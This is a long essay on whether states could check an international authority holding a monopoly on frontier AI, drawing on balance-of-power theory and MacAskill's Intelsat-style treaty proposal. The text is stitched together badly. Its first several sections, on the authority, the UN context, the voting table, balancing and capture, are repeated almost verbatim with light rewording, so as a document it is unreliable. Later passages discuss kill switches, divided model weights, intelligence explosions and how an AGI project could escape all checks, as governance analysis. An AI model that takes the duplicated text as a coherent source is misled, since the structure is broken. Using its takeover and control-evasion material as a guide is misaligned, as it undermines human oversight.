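# Whether states could rebalance against an international authority with superior AI capability

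## What the authority would be and what rebalancing would mean

Balance-of-power theory in international relations is best known for predicting that when one state becomes much stronger than the rest, the weaker states, which want above all to survive, will arm themselves or ally until nobody can dominate them. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create a new kind of strong power, an international body ("the authority") that alone may develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Supporters hope that this monopoly would end the race between companies and between states, leaving time to make the technology safe. It would also give the authority a great deal of power, which raises the question of whether states could still check it if they came to fear it.

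To rebalance against the authority, a member state would have to regain the frontier AI it had deliberately given up by treaty. By contrast, a state that faces a rising neighbour still has whatever army it had before.

No such authority exists. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AllAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists shared testing methods, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models among its parts, but does not list a ban on national or private development. The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting, in July, had no mandate to produce a treaty, according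 to GDN Online. The United States and China have a dialogue on "superintelligence" and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Evidence about the authority therefore has to come from history, models and an AI industry that works under quite different rules.

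### A concrete design: Intelsat for AGI

Most proposals on this scale are vague about who would belong and how they would vote. The philosopher William MacAskill tried to be specific in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. It includes a plain-English draft of a founding treaty. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply. The project would build AGI and then superintelligence.

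Nine countries would found it. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves China off because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it at the start. Any country could join later, including these two, and companies could invest. He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

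The monopoly depends on a limit on training. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations) unless the project approved. They would also accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could move the threshold as algorithms improved. Outsiders would receive a share of the profits and other benefits if they respected the limit, but would lose all AI-related trade if they broke it. To gain a decisive lead, the project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

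Whether the authority would have a monopoly depends a good deal on China. If China stayed out and kept training its own models, the authority would have a rival from its first day, and states that feared it could turn to China. The relevant case here is the harder one, in which MacAskill gets what he wants and nobody outside the project is near the frontier.

Votes would follow equity, which he divides like this:

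| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

The United States could make any ordinary decision alone, but major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These cover which company gets the contract, what values and constraints the AI should have, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who is in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

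Everyone except the United States holds 48% between them, so they cannot pass anything it opposes. To win a major vote, the United States needs about 15 more points. It could get them from all eight other founders, which would bring the total to 67%, only just enough, or from later investors without the support of any other founder. MacAskill's summary of the proposal prevents the second route by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so that any four of the nine could block a major decision. His draft treaty text omits this condition. Without it, the United States might even be able to take major decisions alone, because companies may buy shares but may not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%.

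MacAskill can't intend that, since one of his main aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, and one more sentence in the treaty would fix it. A harder problem to fix is that, under these numbers, the other members could not lawfully punish the United States for breaking the rules, or vote to end the project, without its agreement, because enforcement and amendment are both major decisions. Voting rules would not stop an American takeover, and MacAskill relies instead on physical safeguards, namely kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders. He defends the 52% as feasible, arguing that the United States leads in AI, that it would not join on worse terms, and that the most likely alternative is American domination with no checks.

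The name comes from Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up the organisation in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5%, so it needed support from at least some European countries. The founders treated these terms as temporary. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and included a procedure for setting up separate systems.

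MacAskill copies the two-stage arrangement. His interim treaty would be replaced by final terms no later than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The other members might then be renegotiating with a body that had possessed AGI for several years, rather than with the operator of a satellite network, as in the original. Their ability to rebalance would depend largely on how much bargaining power they still had.

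### Balancing and bandwagoning

A state can respond to a stronger power by building up its own capability, which political scientists call internal balancing. Britain did this before the First World War, when Germany built a large battle fleet and Britain outbuilt it. External balancing means allying with other states to offset the stronger one. In the same period, France and Russia formed an alliance, and Britain and Russia later settled their differences in the entente of 1907. Walt observes in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that Germany's leaders had thought such alignments impossible, and that their own conduct helped to create them. A state can instead side with the stronger power, for safety or for gain, which is called bandwagoning. Bulgaria had both motives when it joined the Axis in March 1941. German troops were waiting across the Danube, and Bulgaria was soon occupying Greek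 and Yugoslav land.

These concepts come from a world of several strong states, and they apply imperfectly to the authority. The theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that where there are more than two great powers, states seek security through both their own efforts and alliances (Waltz, *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000)). Alliances presumably add less as the number of strong states falls, because fewer worthwhile partners remain. A monopoly would leave only one frontier AI power.

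The theory in Waltz's earlier book, *Theory of International Politics*, applies only where two or more states look after themselves with no superior authority over them, as the study notes at adambrown.info explain. The international authority might be such a superior. If it could compel its members, their attempts to check it would be more like secession or revolt than like anything Britain did in 1907, and Waltz's theory would be of little use in predicting whether they would succeed. If it could not, it would be one more strong player among states, and the usual predictions might hold. Whether it could compel them would depend not on the treaty alone but also on how far ahead the authority was and what it still needed from others.

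### Who the states would be balancing against

Fear of the authority could mean fear of the organisation itself, whose directors might stop obeying the governments on its board and use its AI systems for their own ends. The companies that do the work might do the same. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leading labs hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the insight into their weaknesses. An authority that acted for itself would threaten every member, including the United States. But it would start without a population or an army, and all its data centres would be on other countries' territory (half of them in the United States, under MacAskill's draft).

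Or states could fear that the strongest member had captured the authority. The monopoly on frontier AI would then be backed by that member's economy, navy and nuclear arsenal, and the counter-coalition, the group of states acting together to check the authority, would lose the member best able to lead it. According to Segal, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for training and running AI, and China had 15%. That leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including MacAskill's other eight founders. These figures are more than a year old and describe a world without the authority, but a coalition without either country would clearly start with very little computing power.

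Under MacAskill's design, I doubt that a captured authority would be easier to recognise, even though a powerful state that dominates its neighbours is a familiar danger.

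## What the authority would be and what rebalancing would mean

Balance-of-power theory, in international relations, seeks to explain what states do when one of them becomes much stronger than the rest. Its best-known prediction is that the weaker states, which want above all to survive, will arm themselves or form alliances until nobody can dominate them. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create a new kind of strong power, an international body ("the authority") with the sole right to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. Supporters hope that this monopoly would end the race between companies and between states, leaving time to make the technology safe. It would also concentrate a great deal of power in one place. If states came to fear the authority, could they still check it?

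Rebalancing against the authority would require a member state to regain the frontier AI it had given up by treaty, whereas a state that faces a rising neighbour still has whatever army it had before.

No such authority exists. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The parts listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, but no ban on national or private development. The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July and was not asked to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. The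 United States and China have a dialogue on "superintelligence" and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Evidence about the authority therefore has to come from history, models and an AI industry that works under quite different rules.

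### A concrete design: Intelsat for AGI

Most proposals on this scale are vague about who would belong and how they would vote. The philosopher William MacAskill tries to be specific in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note he wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. The note includes a plain-English draft of a founding treaty, which he presents as work in progress and expects to be wrong in many of its details. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply.

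Nine countries would found the authority. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join, and leaves China off because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Both could join later, as could any other country, and companies could invest. He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

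The monopoly depends on a limit on training. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) unless the project approved. They would also accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could move the threshold as algorithms improved. Outsiders that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and other benefits, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade. To get decisively ahead, the project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

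Whether the authority would have a monopoly depends a good deal on China. If China stayed out and kept training its own models, the authority would have a rival from its first day, and states that feared it could turn to China. Rebalancing would be harder if, as MacAskill wants, nobody outside the project were near the frontier.

Votes would follow equity, which he divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
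| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

The United States could make any ordinary decision alone, but these major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes: which company gets the contract, what constraints to put on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who is in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

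Everyone except the United States holds 48% between them, so nothing can pass against American wishes. To win a major vote, the United States needs about 15 more points. It could get them from all eight other founders, which would bring the total to 67%, only just enough, or from later investors without the support of any other founder. MacAskill's summary of the proposal rules out the second route by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so that any four of the nine could block a major decision. His draft treaty text omits this condition. Without it, the United States might even be able to take major decisions by itself, because companies may buy shares but may not vote them. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%.

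That can't be what MacAskill intends, since one of his main aims is that no single country ends up controlling superintelligence, and one more sentence in the treaty would fix it. The other members also could not lawfully punish the United States for breaking the rules, or vote to end the project, without American agreement, because enforcement and amendment are both major decisions. This consequence of the numbers is harder to fix. MacAskill relies on physical safeguards against an outright American takeover, namely kill switches in the data centres and model weights divided among the founders. He defends the 52% on grounds of feasibility, since the United States already dominates AI and the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination anyway.

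The name comes from Intelsat, a real organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision required a further 12.5%, so it needed at least some European support. The founders treated these terms as temporary. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and included a procedure for setting up separate systems.

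MacAskill copies the two-stage arrangement. His treaty is interim, with final terms to follow within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. The other members in the original arrangement renegotiated the terms of a satellite network, but under MacAskill's treaty they might be renegotiating with a body that had possessed AGI for several years. Whether they could rebalance would depend almost entirely on how much bargaining power they still had by then.

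### Balancing and bandwagoning

A state can respond to a stronger power by building up its own capability, which political scientists call internal balancing. When Germany built a large battle fleet before the First World War, Britain outbuilt it. External balancing means allying with other states to offset the stronger one. France and Russia allied in the 1890s, and Britain and Russia settled their differences in 1907. Walt observes in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that Germany's leaders had believed such alignments impossible, but helped create them through their own actions. Instead of balancing, a state can bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger power for safety or gain. Bulgaria had both motives when it joined the Axis in March 1941. German troops were waiting across the Danube, and Bulgaria was soon occupying Greek and Yugoslav land.

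These concepts come from a world of several strong states, and they apply imperfectly to the authority. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that where there are more than two great powers, states seek security through both their own efforts and alliances. Alliances presumably add less security as the number of strong states falls, because there are fewer useful partners, and a monopoly would leave only one frontier AI power.

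Waltz's earlier book, *Theory of International Politics*, applies its theory only where two or more states look after themselves with no superior authority over them, as the study notes at adambrown.info explain. The international authority might be such a superior. If it could compel its members, their attempts to check it would look more like secession or revolt than like anything Britain did in 1907, and Waltz's theory would offer little guide to their chances. If it could not, it would be one more strong player among states, and the usual predictions might hold. The treaty alone wouldn't settle which case applied, because much would depend on how far ahead the authority was and what it still needed from others.

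### Who the states would be balancing against

States that fear the authority might fear the organisation itself, whose directors could stop obeying the governments on its board and use its AI systems for their own ends. The companies that do the work might do the same. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the leading labs hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the insight into their weaknesses. An authority that acted for itself would threaten every member, including the United States. It would also start without a population or an army, and all its data centres would be on the territory of states, with half of them in the United States under MacAskill's draft.

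Or states could fear that the strongest member had captured the authority. That member would then have a monopoly on frontier AI as well as its own economy, navy and nuclear arsenal, and the counter-coalition, the states acting together to check the authority, would lose the country best able to lead it. Segal's figures give a rough idea of that loss. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of computing power for training and running AI, and China had 15%. That leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including MacAskill's other eight founders. The figures are more than a year old and describe a world without the authority, but a coalition without either country would start with very little computing power.

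Although a state that dominates its neighbours is a familiar danger, capture of the authority might be hard to recognise under MacAskill's design. He tells American readers that the project would give their country a monopoly "which it largely controls". With 52% of the votes, the United States could choose managers, budgets and research priorities through ordinary decisions, without using force. A workable test of capture might be whether it can get its way on major decisions when most of the other founders object. Even then, governments could disagree for a long time about whether the test had been met, and about whether Washington, the directors or a contractor was really in charge.

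### What would count as success

The most ambitious aim is matching, in which a state or coalition builds AI about as capable as the authority's. This is what balancing usually means, and Intelsat's partners found it hard even for satellites. Forethought recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because their technology was not good enough. The Soviet Union launched a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small.

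Refusal is a less demanding goal, which a state achieves if it can turn down the authority's demands and live with the consequences. A state with no frontier AI might manage this if it had nuclear weapons that still deterred the authority, or if it made a machine the authority could not do without. Refusal is also a matter of degree, since a government able to reject an open ultimatum may have no defence against covert influence on its elections. A very modest version came up at the November summit in Barbados, where the prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. That would let a small country stop using a product, but would not enable it to defy the product's maker.

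Dissolution means ending the authority, or at least its monopoly. Members can do this without matching the authority's capability if they can physically switch off the data centres. Building a successful rival wouldn't dissolve the authority, since it would leave the world with two AI powers. Dissolution also raises the problem of who keeps the trained models afterwards. Intelsat ended as an intergovernmental body when it was privatised in 2001, but that took 37 years. It also came after competitors had taken some of its business and the United States, with the Cold War over, had lost much of its reason to care.

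Any of these outcomes would take means, coordination and time. MacAskill's note lists means that other countries could use as leverage over the United States before any project exists. They could withhold chips and the machines that make them, forbid their citizens to work on American AI, close their markets, start a joint programme on the model of Airbus or, at the extreme, attack data centres. He adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the countries making them would be asking for little. States trying to rebalance would be asking for a great deal, so their threats would have to be much more credible. Members of the authority would also have already given up the right to start a joint programme.

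Coordination is a problem because each government would prefer that others take the risk, and because the authority could reward those that stayed loyal. States would also need time to notice the danger, agree on it and build something. More of one requirement can make up for less of another. A country that has kept its chips and engineers needs less time, and a coalition whose members already trust each other can act on weaker evidence. Intelsat's members could wait until 1973 for better terms and until the 1980s for regional satellites, because a satellite network cannot design its own successor. Frontier AI might be able to, which would leave states less time to respond.

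## The view that states would balance against it

The argument that states would check the authority can start from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which derives balancing from two conditions, that no government stands above the states and that the states want to survive. The theory doesn't require governments to be wise, to like one another, or even to want a balance of power.

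### Waltz's mechanism

States have no equivalent of a police force, since no one is both obliged to help a state under attack and able to do so. Waltz calls this condition anarchy, meaning only that there is no government above the states. Anarchy can be peaceful, but each state must still provide for its own security and watch what others could do to it, because friendly governments can fall and no one enforces their promises. Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that this would hold even if every state were a democracy.

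Waltz assumes that states want at least to survive. Some want much more, but they cannot get it if they lose their independence. When one state becomes much more powerful than the rest, the others therefore have reason to worry whatever its leaders intend, and they arm or look for allies. Waltz contrasts this with the race to lead a political party. Once one candidate looks likely to win, the other candidates' supporters hurry to join that candidate, because defeat does them little harm and the winner has jobs to hand out. Among states, the winner may threaten the losers' existence, so weaker states join the weaker side if they are free to choose. Waltz adds that they are safer there only if the coalition becomes strong enough to deter an attack.

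States also copy what works. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other continental powers and Japan set up general staffs on the Prussian model. Waltz borrows the reasoning from economics, where firms converge on efficient methods because those that don't will go bankrupt. Governments that fail to copy a successful rival risk losing wars and territory. A balance can therefore form even if every state would rather dominate the others. If frontier AI proved as useful as its developers expect, states would have very strong reasons to copy it.

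These are pressures on governments, and governments may ignore them. Waltz describes several ways balancing can fail. The dominant power may suppress it, as he thinks the United States did in Europe. Weak and divided states may be unable to combine even when amply provoked, which he says has long been the case in the Western Hemisphere. Other states neglect their security, and some of them are invaded or dismembered. He predicts that a disrupted balance will return one day, but concedes that the theory cannot specify when.

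### Layne on unipolar moments

Most of the rulers Waltz cites as provoking a balance, from the Habsburg emperor Charles V to Hitler, met resistance while they were still trying to dominate Europe. The authority, however, would start out dominant, at least in AI. A closer parallel is the United States after the Soviet collapse. Applying the same theory, *The Unipolar Illusion* (Layne, 1993) predicted that American predominance would give way to a world of several great powers between 2000 and 2010.

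Layne argues that economies grow at different rates, so a leader's advantage in wealth and technology shrinks as other states catch up. He adds that because these states live under anarchy, they turn their new wealth into military power, partly out of fear of the leader. Layne found this pattern in two earlier periods. In 1660 France was the only great power in Europe, but by 1713, after decades of war against Louis XIV, England and Habsburg Austria had become great powers too. Britain was the only great power in about 1860, and fifty years later its rivals included Germany, the United States and Japan.

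Layne was arguing against an actual policy. A Pentagon planning draft leaked to the *New York Times* in March 1992 proposed to take enough account of other industrial countries' interests to discourage them from challenging American leadership, and to deter possible competitors from even aspiring to a larger role. The Pentagon removed this language from later drafts, but Layne believed that it reflected official thinking.

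MacAskill's proposal for Forethought includes a similar offer to outsiders. Those that respected the training limit would get a share of the profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. On Layne's reasoning, this would not reassure them for long, because the authority's future leaders could break the promise and nobody would be strong enough to hold them to it. Waltz makes the same point about the United States: even if a dominant power behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it may do later. He also expects dominant powers to exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. That seems to fit a state that had captured the authority better than an organisation funded by its members.

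In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne acknowledged that his and Waltz's forecast had obviously been wrong. He still thought the reasoning was correct, and suggested that China's rise might gradually be bearing it out. He explained that they had missed that the second-tier powers felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it, and that Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had problems at home. They had also underestimated how much harder it is to balance against a state that is already dominant than against one that is still rising. States would face the same difficulty in balancing against an international authority that began with a monopoly.

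China is better evidence for Layne now than it was in 2006, because it has become the main rival of the United States militarily and in AI. But its rise took decades, and it is unclear how much of it was balancing. China would have wanted to be rich whether or not another state was predominant, and so would Germany and the United States in the decades after 1860.

If uneven growth explains most of what happened in these cases, they give states under the authority less reason to expect that they could rebalance. The treaty would forbid members to catch up in frontier AI, the field where they would most need to. Ordinary economic growth might give a member more engineers and electricity, but the member could not develop frontier AI without deciding to break the treaty. Balancing would therefore have to be deliberate, and Layne's argument has weaker support for deliberate balancing than for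 uneven growth.

### The argument from delegated powers

Waltz and Layne did not have an AI authority in mind, but someone who accepts their theory could argue that such an authority would be easier to check than the United States ever was, because so little of its power would be its own.

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz ranks states by how they score across population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence, so excelling at one of these does not make a state a great power. The authority would lead the world in one technology but would have no population or territory. Its members would keep their armies and, in several cases, their nuclear weapons. Waltz wrote of Japan that a state with most but not all of a great power's capabilities is vulnerable to states that have the rest, and the authority would lack more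 of those capabilities than Japan did.

On paper, the authority would also depend considerably on its members. The founders would host the data centres and have access to the kill switches, and under the Forethought proposal nobody could decrypt the model weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A state facing an ordinary great power has to build a counterweight, whereas members of the authority might only have to withdraw what they had provided. How much the authority would depend on them in practice is a large, separate question.

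The history of institutions gives this some support. Waltz holds that strong states create international institutions, which survive in their original form only while they serve, or seem to serve, their creators' main interests. His example is the Bretton Woods monetary system, under which the United States had promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. President Nixon suspended that promise in 1971, when the arrangement no longer suited the United States, and he didn't need a rival bloc to form first.

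The United States was also the strongest member of that system, and the others had to accept its decision. Withdrawal by a small member such as New Zealand would have had less effect. The argument from delegated powers is therefore most convincing when the organisation itself has gone rogue and all the members, including the United States, want their powers back. If the United States had captured the authority, most of the delegated power would be American, and the other members could withdraw only their own share, much of which the United States could do without. They would then face Waltz's original problem of how weaker states can balance against a very strong one.

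Members might also disagree about whether to take back the powers they had delegated. The American states delegated powers to a federal government in the 1780s, and eleven states tried to take those powers back in 1860 and 1861. The federal government had a regular army of only about 16,000 men, but it defeated the eleven with soldiers raised largely from the states that stayed loyal. An authority without an army could likewise defeat dissenting members if enough of the others were willing to fight for it.

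The authority's lack of a population might not always limit it. If it had AGI in MacAskill's sense, along with enough robots and factories, it would have a substitute for workers and eventually for soldiers. The argument from delegated powers is therefore much stronger in the authority's first years than it would be after a long period of success.

### Where the theory stops

A more basic difficulty is the theory's assumption of anarchy, which would be false if the authority could compel states to obey.

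Better AI would not end anarchy by itself. Waltz distinguishes common changes in the international system from changes of the system. He counts nuclear weapons as the greatest change in the system in modern history, but points out that states still had to look after themselves after those weapons appeared. An AI arms race would presumably also be a change in the system. Creating a body that could disarm a state, or reliably protect it from its neighbours, would be a change of the system, and Waltz accepts that the past would then be no guide.

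He does discuss the period before a world government forms. In the 1979 book, he argues that states could not entrust a central agency with real powers unless it was strong enough to protect them, but that the stronger it was, the more reason they would have to struggle for control of it. He concludes that the prospect of world government would be an invitation to prepare for "world civil war". Applied to AI, this implies that states would refuse to found the authority, or would spend its early years fighting over who ran it. It does not predict what they would do after somebody had won. The comparison with party politics even suggests that bandwagoning might then be normal, provided that the losers expected to keep their lives and most of their freedoms.

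Relying on Waltz here is awkward because the question of rebalancing arises only if governments have already signed the treaty and given up frontier AI, which is the least likely choice under his theory. Either the theory is wrong about those governments or they had a reason for signing that is consistent with it.

Joining the authority may be a form of balancing. Other countries would face a United States that might build AGI alone, and having a vote and a kill switch could look like the best available check on it. MacAskill expects the other democracies to bargain better and constrain the United States more if they form a coalition before approaching it. Governments that joined for this reason would still distrust the strongest member and would probably be quick to notice an attempt to capture the authority. If they had instead joined because an accident had made them afraid of AI, their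 joining would be much weaker evidence of how they would treat a threatening authority later.

### Anarchy by degrees

A defender of the theory can best reply that anarchy comes in degrees. Layne cites John Mearsheimer's view that the system becomes hierarchical if one state achieves hegemony, but also Robert Gilpin's observation that no state has ever completely controlled an international system. On Layne's account, the United States made Western Europe more hierarchical after 1945 without turning its allies into provinces. Despite its overwhelming power, it failed to get its way in Vietnam or to make North Korea and Iran give up their nuclear programmes. The authority might likewise be able to stop large training runs but have little control over what its members did with their armies. The members would then still be partly responsible for their own security, so some of the pressure to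 balance would remain.

Layne calls what states do in this middle condition leash-slipping. A state that does not expect the hegemon to attack it still builds up military power so that it can run an independent foreign policy. France under de Gaulle, for example, tested its own nuclear weapon in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, but remained an American ally. Members of the authority might do the same simply because they dislike depending on it, long before they agree that it is dangerous. They would have less room than France had, because the AI treaty would forbid the training run, whereas the North Atlantic Treaty did not forbid members to build a bomb.

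A defender can also say that the authority would not be able to compel everyone on the day it opened, so for a time anarchy would still hold and the theory would still apply. MacAskill expects governments that believe AGI is close to behave very differently from governments today, because they would fear total disempowerment, and he thinks threats that now seem far-fetched could become plausible. That fear might produce the kind of resistance that American predominance never did.

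But states might have only a short time to balance. Waltz wrote in 2000 that although the new balance was emerging slowly, in historical perspective it would come "in the blink of an eye". A delay of thirty years matters little to a theory about the rise and fall of great powers, but it would be far too long for states that had perhaps two or three years before the authority could enforce its will. The theory gives good reason to expect that these states would want a counterweight, and almost no reason to expect that they would build one in time. Waltz's proviso about weaker coalitions also matters here, because governments that thought no coalition could become strong enough to deter the authority would have little reason to join one.

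## The view that a large enough lead ends balancing

Waltz thought that weaker states were safer in a coalition only if the coalition could become strong enough to deter the leader. He left open what they would do if no coalition could become that strong. About a decade before Layne's forecast period ended, the political scientist William Wohlforth (1999) answered that question in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, arguing that American predominance was both peaceful and durable. He kept Waltz's assumptions but drew the opposite conclusion about a state already far ahead.

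### The unipolar threshold

Wohlforth explains in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002) that in any international system, once enough power is concentrated in the strongest state, the others would lose too much by counterbalancing for it to be worth trying. He calls a system unipolar once the strongest state has passed this threshold. Each gain by the leader gives the others more reason to combine until that point, after which each further gain makes them less likely to. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) add that balance-of-power theory predicts only that states will try to stop a hegemon from rising, and makes no prediction about an established one.

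The argument is that balancing becomes too difficult and expensive, even for states that detest the leading state. A coalition that restores the balance makes every state safer, including those that stayed out, so each government would rather leave the work to others. Members have to agree on who leads the coalition and who pays, and they give up some freedom of action. These problems get worse as the leading state grows stronger, because the coalition has to be larger and better coordinated, and the leading state can offer more to any member willing to desert. A state that arms alone must copy methods the leading state spent decades developing. It also diverts money from nearer dangers, since most states have more to fear from their neighbours than from a power across an ocean.

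A simple calculation shows how a more threatening leader can meet less resistance. A state gains by joining a coalition if

Δp × B > C

where Δp is how much its joining raises the coalition's chance of success, B is what success is worth to it, and C is the cost, including any punishment. Suppose that joining against a rising power raises the chance from 40% to 60%, and that success is worth 100. The state should then be willing to pay up to 20. Now suppose that an established power is five times as threatening, so success is worth 500, but that joining raises the chance only from 1% to 2%. The state should pay no more than 5, and the cost has probably gone up.

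These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on B. The United States of 1999 did not threaten to end the independence of Germany or Japan. If governments believed that the authority would permanently disempower them, they might rationally accept enormous losses for one extra percentage point. The threshold would still exist, but it would be higher than the one Wohlforth had in mind.

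Wohlforth's main historical example is Europe in May 1811. Five coalitions against France had failed, and Russia, which was still free to choose, was cooperating with Napoleon against Britain. Wohlforth thinks France had passed the threshold during these years. It fell back mainly because events in Spain and Russia showed that it was weaker than the other powers had supposed, and they then joined the winning side one by one. States that submit to a leader may therefore turn on it quickly if it suffers a setback, provided they have kept their armies, as Austria and Prussia had in 1813.

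Wohlforth gives no figure for the lead at which balancing ends, which he says varies with the number and location of the states. In 2006 the United States accounted for about 66% of military spending and 46% of GDP among the seven major powers, and Brooks and Wohlforth placed it well past the threshold. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they argued that the world was still unipolar. Shifrinson's reply, republished by the Cato Institute, used the same indicators but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* adds that a leader's position also depends on its strategy and on how destructive a war with a challenger would be. If scholars can't agree about a country whose budget is public, governments would find it very hard to tell whether an authority with secret models had passed the threshold.

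Much of the argument fits the authority better than it fits the United States. The treaty would make the monopoly the lawful status quo, so a government that tried to restore the balance would be breaking the rules. Members would have closed or merged their own AI programmes, expecting the authority to provide what they needed. They might also worry more about one another than about a body with no territorial claims.

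Wohlforth's argument fits an authority with superior AI less well in one important respect. He stresses that the United States led in every major kind of power at once, whereas earlier leaders had been strong either on land, or at sea and in trade. When a leader has only one kind of strength, he writes, other states try to make the other kinds count for more. An authority that was ahead only in AI would invite the same response, unless it could use AI to gain the other kinds of power.

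### Decisive strategic advantage

Some writers believe a large enough lead could end balancing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely, and calls it "not at all clear" that AI will make such an advantage possible.

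Either definition requires much more than the unipolar threshold. Once a leader has passed that threshold, other states stop trying to match it, but some can still refuse its demands. The United States had no equal in 2002, yet it could not have safely disarmed Russia. An authority with a decisive strategic advantage could also overcome refusal and prevent its members from switching off its data centres. The authority might therefore discourage anyone from building a rival long before it could make every state obey.

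The usual route to a decisive advantage is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then do that work faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that in a rapid explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

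### From the first AGI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, contains the most direct argument that an AGI project could escape all checks. It assumes that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can make an AGI act on the values and instructions they choose. It also assumes that the project's governing board will have the final say over those values, including wherever the AGI's written constitution is unclear. The project would then control both its AGI and whatever that AGI built.

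Forethought describes control by the board as only the most obvious approach, and the founders could choose another. Under MacAskill's treaty, decisions about the AI's values need two-thirds of the votes, so whoever could assemble that majority would have control. A constitution that the board could not change would further weaken the premise.

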